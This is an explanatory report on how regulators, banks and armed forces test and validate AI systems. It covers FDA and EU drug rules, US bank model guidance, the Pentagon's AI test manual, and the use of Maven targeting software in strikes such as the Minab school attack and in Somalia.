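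The devices in that review came to market before the 2025 draft. The draft recommends that summaries describe the test data, whether that data was independent of the training data, and the statistical uncertainty of the predictions. Companies would still leave out anything they consider a trade secret.

### Seven steps for AI in drug submissions

Drug companies also use AI to produce evidence about drugs, for example to predict which patients will have a bad reaction. The FDA published a separate draft on this in January 2025. It does not cover AI that only helps to discover drugs. Its central idea is that a company can't show a model to be credible in general, only for one context of use, meaning a specific role in a specific decision. The draft sets out seven steps:

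1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the risk of using the model.
4. Plan how to establish that its output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

The third step determines how demanding the others should be. Risk depends on the model's influence (how much its output counts relative to other evidence) and on the consequences of a wrong decision.

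In one FDA example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly classified as low-risk could have the reaction far from help, so the consequence of an error is also high. The overall risk is therefore high.

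Suppose 1,000 people join the trial and 2% have the reaction, so 20 people need hospital care. A model that wrongly labels 5% of those 20 as low risk would send one of them home. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 5% of reactions, the company needs about 60 reactions with no misses, by the rule of three. At a reaction rate of 2%, that takes records from about 3,000 earlier patients.

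The company could reduce the risk by changing how it uses the model, without improving the model. Suppose participants can go home only if a blood test is also normal, and the test catches 80% of the people the model misses. The expected number who react at home would then fall from 1 to 0.2 per trial. This table rates three possible uses of the same model.

| Use of the model | Influence | Consequence of an error | Risk |
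|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone who goes home | High | Life-threatening reaction without care | High |
| Sends people home only if a blood test is also normal | Lower | Life-threatening reaction without care | Medium |
| Decides who gets a follow-up questionnaire first | High | Some late questionnaires | Low |

The same accuracy figure could be high enough for the questionnaires and far too low for sending people home. If the evidence falls short at the seventh step, a company can add other evidence, test more thoroughly, put more controls around the model, change the model, or give up that use.

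The ratings are a matter of judgement, and a company has an interest in rating its model's influence as low. Companies often justify a low rating by having a doctor approve each decision, but the model's influence depends on what the doctor does. If doctors accept nearly everything the model recommends, as people under automation bias tend to, the model has nearly as much influence as one that decides alone. A blood test is a better safeguard because the model's answer can't affect its result, though the 80% figure holds only if the test doesn't tend to fail on the same patients as the model.

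### Europe's draft rules for drug factories

A drug factory might use a neural network to inspect photographs of filled vials and reject any that contain glass. The European Commission published draft rules for such systems, called Annex 22, in July 2025. They would join the EU's good manufacturing practice rules, which drug makers must follow, so they would bind companies more tightly than the FDA's recommendations do. They apply to critical uses of AI, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

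The draft requires a factory to describe exactly what the model will do and what inputs it will receive, including rare ones. The factory must then set acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. This is a sensible standard, but it requires the factory to know how well the old process worked, and many may never have measured it.

Suppose human inspectors catch 90% of defective vials, and the network catches 184 of 200 in its test, or 92%. It appears to pass, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 95%, so the network could easily be worse than the inspectors. The factory would need more defective vials to find out, and a well-run factory doesn't produce many.

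The draft also requires independent test data. People who have seen this data should not train the model, and experts have to verify its labels. The system should record which features of an image led to each decision, so that someone can check whether the network responded to the glass or, say, to a reflection that happened to appear with it in the training photographs.

Under a short section on confidence, the system should record a confidence score for each classification during testing, where applicable. The factory should set a threshold so that the model classifies a vial only when suitable, and should consider having it return "undecided" when confidence is very low. An inspector can then look at the vial.

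This is one of the few official rules that treat confidence as something to test. However, it calls for a record of the scores and a threshold without calling for a check that the scores match the error rate. A network that gave vials with an unfamiliar kind of defect a 99% score for being acceptable would pass them instead of marking them "undecided". The recorded scores would at least let an inspector check calibration on the test vials. Another part of the draft calls for factories to monitor whether new inputs still resemble the tested ones, which offers some protection against unfamiliar defects.

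Annex 22 allows only static, deterministic models in critical uses. A static model doesn't keep learning while the factory uses it, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. These limits make test results a better guide to how the model will perform in use. If the model changed every night, last month's test would describe a different model. If it gave varying answers about the same photograph, one correct answer would be weaker evidence that the next would be correct.

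Neither property makes a model accurate, and a slightly different photograph of the same vial may still get a different answer.

The draft separately excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses. A factory could use them for other work, such as drafting training material, if qualified staff take responsibility for the output. The final annex may be less strict, because a workshop in mid-2026 reconsidered the exclusion.

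### How banks check their models

Banks have validated models for much longer than most hospitals have. They use models to estimate how many borrowers will default or what a portfolio might lose, and to flag payments that look like money laundering. In 2011, two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which shaped bank practice for 15 years.

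Validators first check conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's theory, data and assumptions suit its purpose. If a bank trained a default model only on loans from years of economic growth, the model might treat a large second mortgage as harmless, because rising house prices had protected borrowers who had one. A validator can spot this problem by reading the documentation, before any loan defaults.

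Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. If the model gave 10,000 loans an average default risk of 2%, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If loans defaulted independently, chance would usually keep the number between about 173 and 227, so 300 defaults would be strong evidence of a bad model. But borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so a validator needs results from several years to tell whether the model or the economy was at fault. This comparison checks the model's calibration. Banks have long had a routine for this check, which medical studies often omit.

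The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people who did not build the model and have no stake in its success. They need enough expertise to find the model's faults and enough authority to get them fixed. If a validator lacks that authority, the bank may use a model even after the validator correctly reports that it underestimates losses.

On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced this guidance with a version that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). It keeps conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring, and lets banks fit their practices to their own risks. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

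The bulletin describes the guidance as not enforceable and says that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act against unsafe or unsound banking under other laws, so they could pursue a bank that lost heavily through reckless use of a model. But an examiner who finds a weak validation process has less basis for criticizing it before losses occur.

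The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers an ordinary machine-learning model that scores loan applications. In April the regulators planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. A request for information only gathers views, so new guidance would take longer.

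### Leaving out generative AI

The European and American exclusions have nearly opposite effects. Annex 22 would forbid a drug factory to use a language model for a critical decision. The US bank guidance allows a bank to use one and gives it no standard for doing so. (Some military testing guidance contains a similar exclusion.)

Existing validation methods work best when a model has a narrow task and a checkable output. A model that predicts loan defaults produces one number per loan, and the bank later learns whether the borrower paid. A language model that summarises a company's accounts can go wrong in thousands of ways, and its errors may never be discovered. Its conceptual soundness is also hard to assess, since a bank usually can't see its training data and researchers only partly understand how it produces answers. A bank that applied the existing methods to such a model could produce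 a lot of documentation but little evidence that the model is reliable.

Suppliers also update language models often, and an update can invalidate earlier evidence. Detailed rules written in 2025 might already require tests for the wrong faults. It seems reasonable for a factory that makes injections to wait for better evidence, because an error there could reach thousands of patients.

Randomness is a weaker argument for the exclusion. A company can fix a language model's weights and have it always pick the most probable token, which makes it static and close to deterministic. The strongest models in the tests by Kelly and colleagues also gave very consistent answers to a repeated question. Requiring identical outputs for identical inputs does not address the harder problem of open-ended inputs.

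The case against the bank exclusion is stronger, because the exclusion leaves banks with the least guidance on the systems they understand least. The guidance covers a team that scores loans with logistic regression, a method statisticians have studied for decades, but not a team that asks a language model to read the applications and recommend decisions. Good banks will validate the language model anyway, but the regulators have removed one reason for other banks to do so.

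Most of the old principles also apply to agents. A bank can have independent staff try to make an agent fail, and it can check the agent's results instead of its wording, as Li and colleagues did with their business tasks. These checks would reveal an agent that succeeds once and then fails on the next attempt, though they aren't a complete validation.

A ban also has drawbacks, which are easy to overlook because nobody records the errors that a better system would have prevented. If a generative model caught 97% of defective vials and the existing process caught 90%, banning the model would let more defective vials through. Such a model may not exist, but the draft would bar a factory from using one even with evidence that it performed better. A better rule might set the same acceptance criteria for every kind of model and require more evidence for those that are harder to test.

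The FDA is considering something closer to this for medical devices. In August 2026, it asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper proposes judging risk on two axes. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) describes them as how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. These axes closely resemble influence and consequence in the drug framework. The devices range from a program that reports a health risk score to one that prescribes medication by itself.

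The paper also raises the idea of assessing a device's competencies before sale, which might suit a system with too many possible answers to test one by one. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* counts 26 questions in it and notes that some of its ideas for controls after sale may need new legal powers. The Chamber, which represents businesses, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them. The FDA has received more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Drafting guidance is another of the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

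Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful devices to patients sooner, and some failures will appear only in real use. But the proposal deserves particular caution, because monitoring works only if someone compares the outputs with the truth and can stop the device when the outputs are wrong. Outside researchers made that comparison for the first sepsis model three years after its release, and more than 100 organisations kept using the model anyway.

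## How armed forces test AI, and what its use in targeting has shown

A hospital can usually find out whether a patient who triggered a sepsis alert had sepsis. After an air strike, the evidence may be under rubble in enemy-held territory, and nobody may ever learn whether the software labelled the target correctly. Armed forces therefore depend heavily on testing a system before they use it. The United States has published detailed rules for such tests. Since 2025, it has pushed to field AI faster, cut the office that oversees testing, and used AI to help choose thousands of targets in Iran.

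### The American test manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how the US armed forces should test systems that contain AI. It covers operational tests, in which the intended users try out the whole system in realistic conditions, and live fire tests, which measure how lethal the system is and how well it survives attack. It also distinguishes four kinds of dataset.

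| Dataset | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Real or synthetic data | Developers train the model on it, and nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance |
| Validation | Same population as the training data | Developers check how well the model is learning and adjust its settings |
| Test | May be the same population again | Developers and testers share it to find the finished model's capabilities and limits |
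| Independent test | No cases in common with the other three | Testers keep it from the developers and use it to judge performance in realistic conditions |

The independent set provides the best evidence because developers can't fit the model to it. It must include conditions that differ from those in training. The Air Force targeting program that was 90% confident but about 25% accurate might well have passed a test on more images from its original angle, but a few hundred overhead images in an independent set would have revealed its low accuracy.

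The manual also calls for the independent set to allow for erroneous inputs and to grow over time, but leaves its minimum size and the pass mark to each programme. The measures it names for a model are accuracy, precision (here meaning positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). It does not include calibration, so a programme can follow the manual without comparing a target classifier's percentages with its error rate.

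Engineers often compress a model to fit the small computer on an armed drone. This can alter the model's outputs, so testers have to consider the effect. They also have to test the model together with the sensors, the other software and the people who will use it. They check whether operators can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. Such a test can measure automation bias, but only if the system gives some wrong answers during it.

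Testing continues after deployment. Each programme needs a plan that identifies which changes, such as a new sensor or data source, require further tests. Testers should help programmes detect drift in the data and return to an earlier version of the system if performance worsens.

As issued in December 2024, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The Department of Defense intends to extend the manual when test procedures for the other types mature. Like the US bank guidance, the manual doesn't forbid the systems it excludes, but it contains no specific procedures for testing them.

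In November 2024, the British Ministry of Defence issued *JSP 936*, a directive on dependable AI. Much of it concerns who is responsible for the risks of an AI project. Parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and the most serious risks need approval at a higher level. The ministry's principles also require AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable". The American manual is more useful for designing a test, but the British directive is clearer about who has to accept the result. An armed force needs both, because a good test achieves little if nobody with authority has to act on a bad score.

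### Fielding new models within 30 days

In January 2026, the US Secretary of Defense issued an AI strategy that aims to put the newest commercial models into military use within 30 days of their public release. It also lets a board waive requirements not set by law. The board could therefore waive the rules about independent datasets and tests with operators, which come from the department's own manual, but not the operational testing that federal law requires for major weapon programmes before full production.

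Thirty days is long enough to run a test that has already been prepared. Twenty operators could judge 3,000 cases in 15 working days at ten cases each per day. But collecting the cases, establishing the right answers and training the operators must come first, and could easily take months. The next model may then arrive before anyone has finished analysing the results.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for speed. By the end of a three-year test, nobody would still be using the model that was tested. Use in the field exposes a system to bad weather, jamming and tired operators, which a test range reproduces poorly, and developers can fix the faults within weeks. Waymo's most convincing evidence also came from real use. The Pentagon does at least plan to collect some evidence. The strategy directs the department to measure how new AI affects its missions, according to *Artificial Intelligence*,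 an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Waymo could learn from its record because it knew how far its cars had driven and could count their crashes. Without such records, field use gives people experience with a system but no error rate. When software predicts that a truck's engine will fail, its users usually find out soon whether it was right, and a mistake does little harm. Applying the same 30-day goal to software that suggests targets makes little sense, because its users may never find out whether it was right, and a mistake can kill people.

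GAO found that the department's oversight of AI was weak even before it had to keep up with this schedule. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and a 2022 plan had identified 64 lines of work to make such uses safe and trustworthy. The office in charge, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, had trouble with collaboration and staffing. GAO recommended that it define roles, responsibilities and a meeting frequency for the forum that discusses these issues. The department lacked these basics even though it wanted to field a new model every few weeks. In August 2025, it also moved the office down a level, so that the office no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary.

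The office that wrote the test manual has shrunk as well. In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, limiting it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive. That year it oversaw 173 weapon programmes, nearly four per person. In June 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* reported that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

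The staff told GAO that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also worried that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. The staff have an interest in defending their own office, and GAO's summary gives no example of a faulty weapon that reached troops. However, a fault that overseers miss may leave no record for GAO to find. The office was still analysing its workload in June.

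### Plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has tested how well and how quickly AI writes battle plans. In a series of exercises called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), officers and software receive the same simulated problems and propose ways to attack or defend. Major General Robert Claude said in September 2025 that in one exercise AI had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human planners had taken about 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the AI's plans were unworkable.

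The AI took about 0.8 seconds per plan and the human team more than five minutes, but much of that advantage could disappear when somebody checks the plans. If an officer needs two minutes for each one, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the human team spent writing three. An officer who stops at the first workable plan might finish in four minutes, or might approve a bad plan that looks workable. The useful measures are therefore the time it takes to reach a plan that has passed a competent check and the share of bad plans that get through.

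The software did much better in a later exercise. The Air Force reported that 97% of the best system's plans were viable, and that machines worked up to 90% faster than traditional methods. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable.

If those figures hold up, the early complaint about unworkable plans is out of date, and the software was both faster and better. But the 97% is the score of the best of several systems, so part of it may be luck. The 48% is surprisingly low for trained officers, perhaps because the problems were very hard or the judges applied criteria that suited the software. An outsider would need the number of plans, the scoring rules and the other systems' scores to assess these explanations. The exercises also gave the planners a simulated situation, so a high score for planning doesn't show that a system can correctly work out who is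 where in a real war.

### What Maven produces

The best-known American system for finding targets is the Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a way to detect objects in drone footage. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) calls Project Maven arguably the US military's most significant AI project to date. The Maven Smart System now combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one screen.

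*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders use the targeting system. They can ask it for a list of targets of one type, such as missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. It can also suggest which unit should attack and with what weapon. Anthropic's Claude model was added to the system in late 2024. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work in a dispute over limits on use, and has recruited other companies, including OpenAI.

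Officials usually praise the system's speed. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), the then head of the agency that runs Maven's computer vision claimed that the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. He also said that a 20-person team had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm from air strikes, reports no error rate for these claims.

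The few public accuracy figures are old and fairly low. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Maven has probably improved since then, but as of 2026 no public data show by how much. People and software may also do better together than either does alone, so the 60% isn't the accuracy of the final decisions.

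Before an attack, someone has to establish that an object exists, what it is, exactly where it is, whether it is a lawful target, and whether all of this is still true. Even perfect object recognition would settle only some of these points, and coordinates give only the location. Coordinates can be correct to within a metre even if the building there has been a school for ten years. An exact hit is therefore evidence that the guidance system is accurate, but not that the attack was justified.

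A list that ranks targets by importance has a similar weakness. It puts a missile battery above a warehouse on the assumption that the battery has been correctly identified. If the first entry has a 60% chance of being correctly identified and the fifth has a 99% chance, the list looks the same as it would with those chances reversed. Ranking can even push errors towards the top, because a civilian building mistaken for a headquarters gets a headquarters' high rank.

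AI can detect a vehicle without identifying the people in it, as a 2019 raid in Syria shows. US forces were attacking the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The vehicle detection was correct, but a survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

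### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports at least 168. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October, so most of what follows comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

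Several accounts trace the error to an outdated target record. The school building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Between 2013 and 2016, it was fenced off from the base and got its own entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. But the "target coding" that the Defense Intelligence Agency sent to Central Command, which ran the war, still labelled the building as military, according to The New York Times (2026). Just Security, a law and policy site, writes that officers reportedly created the strike coordinates from this record without checking it against current images.

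In September 2026, the Chinese news site Phoenix relayed American reporting on the inquiry in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*. According to that reporting, a US analyst had recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures that investigators found.

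The campaign's use of AI is undisputed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. Reports conflict on what the software did with the school.

| Source | Date | Account of AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, quoted by Klare | March | Officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error |
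| Albergotti | March | People had put the base on a target list compiled over decades, and human reviewers missed the change |
| Klare | May | AI's role was unclear, though the site had reached an AI-generated list without enough supervision |
| Phoenix | September | Some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information |
| EconoTimes, relaying Bloomberg | October | Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and some staff trusted it too much |

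Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, relies on former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign. The later account in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relies on people involved in the internal review, who probably knew more. None of the accounts is backed by a public document that would settle the matter, and none describes the software as ordering or carrying out the attack.

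The accounts can be reconciled. People could have left the wrong label in the database, and Maven could then have copied it into a list of recommended targets. In that case the software didn't create the error, but it may have made an old entry look freshly checked. According to Phoenix, Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. If some staff believed that Maven was identifying those gaps, then nobody was doing so. This kind of apparent reliability is particularly dangerous because the list made it look as though a check had taken place.

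Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a search of the internet or newer satellite images would have revealed a school. That may be true of a well-designed system, but a program can find a note only if it has access to the database containing it, and it compares old and new images only if someone sets it up to do so. Human reviewers could have requested a computer-vision comparison, but Albergotti could not establish whether they did.

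The test manual offers a way to find out in advance. Without any new technology, testers could plant outdated entries in a copy of the target database, such as a clinic still listed as a barracks, and then have officers plan strikes with Maven at wartime speed. If officers and software together caught all of 60 planted errors, testers could be 95% confident that the combination would miss fewer than 5% of similar ones. If a few errors got through, testers could see who had wrongly assumed that someone else was checking.

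The time allowed for review would be a critical condition in that test. Klare reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested about 1,000 on the first day. At five minutes each, reviewing those 1,000 would take about 83 hours, or about four hours each for 20 reviewers. A reviewer may be able to confirm in five minutes that a radar station is still there, but could hardly discover in that time that part of a naval base has become a school.

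Shortening this review saves less time than it seems to if the people who would have caught the errors are missing. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the school before the strike, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by EconoTimes, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their role. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. An extreme example comes from an Israeli intelligence source who described using Lavender, a program that at one stage listed 37,000 potential targets in Gaza. He told of spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval", as quoted by Airwars. This is one person's account, but at his pace a single officer could approve the whole list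 in about 206 hours.

Even if 99% of the campaign's 13,000 targets were correctly identified, 130 were not. At 99.9%, 13 would still be wrong. Neither the strike on one school, however terrible, nor the White House's assertion that every target was legitimate is enough to establish whether the error rate was high or low. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the Minab strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the November elections.

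### Civilian deaths in Somalia

No one can tell from a single strike whether AI makes targeting better or worse, so Airwars looked for a pattern. According to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven arrived at a base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the numbers, from which the deaths per strike in this table are calculated.

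| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

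That higher rate could be chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The difference between those shares is about six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of roughly 4 points to a rise of 17. Deaths per strike are even less stable, because a single strike can kill dozens of people. The data are compatible both with strikes having become considerably more dangerous to civilians and with no change.

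Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened the rules for strikes, which had required officers to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Around the same time, the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk to civilians, even without the software.

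The most serious problem is that nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven. It might explain a good deal of the trend if it contributed to nearly all of the 153, but it could hardly do so if it contributed to ten. Researchers would normally compare the conflict with a similar one fought without AI, but Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the same month, so neither war can serve as that comparison.

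The Somalia data therefore can't support the claim that Maven caused more civilian deaths. Bot Mutiny quotes Shabibi's own article as calling it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. His narrower claim, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, is fair, and it matters because Palantir describes its technology as critical to protecting civilians. The headline of his version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is true but encourages readers to conclude that AI caused the rise, which the data can't show.

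Maven could also have increased civilian deaths without making any single strike less accurate. The project aimed to find more targets faster. If that led to more strikes and the risk per strike stayed the same, more civilians would die. Comparing only how accurately AI and people identify targets would not reveal this effect.

### Why strikes are hard to score

The military's answers about one death in Iraq show how little the records contain. In February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that the strikes had unintentionally killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting,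 then said Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 the technology officer had described.

An organisation that can't tell which decisions used a system can't calculate the system's error rate. At least for targeting, this undermines the argument that use in the field produces evidence. Central Command may hold better records than its spokesperson knew of, but Airwars had reviewed hundreds of military assessments of civilian harm and found none that looked into the technology used in a strike.

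Even with complete records, it would be difficult to judge whether a strike hit the right target. The attack often destroys the evidence, and the military may have no one on the ground to examine the site. The two sides can also disagree about whether a dead man was a fighter. Damage assessments mainly measure whether a weapon destroyed what it hit, so destroying a school can count as a success just as destroying a barracks does. Klare writes that Maven can process these assessments and produce new target lists within minutes. A mistaken identification could go through this whole process without anyone recording an error.

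Errors can also take a long time to come to light. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) concerns attacks in Yemen in 2025 that the United States acknowledged only the following August. By then, developers could have replaced a model several times. Outsiders now have even less information about strikes in Somalia. Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and has announced at least 104 strikes there in 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

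Strikes also reveal only false identifications. If Maven labels a civilian truck as a launcher and forces strike it, someone may eventually find out. But if Maven overlooks a real launcher, or an officer rejects a correct suggestion, the launcher remains and nobody connects its next attack with the earlier mistake. An accuracy estimate based only on attacked targets would leave out these missed launchers.

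The Pentagon could still learn a lot from a sample. It would need to log whether AI suggested each target and with what confidence, what evidence the reviewer saw, and what the reviewer changed. Analysts not involved in the original decisions could then investigate targets drawn at random, including some that officers had rejected. If they examined 300 of the 13,000 targets in Iran and found every one correctly identified, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the whole list, or 130 targets, were wrong. They might want to examine more to lower that limit. The Pentagon could publish only the totals and keep the rest secret.
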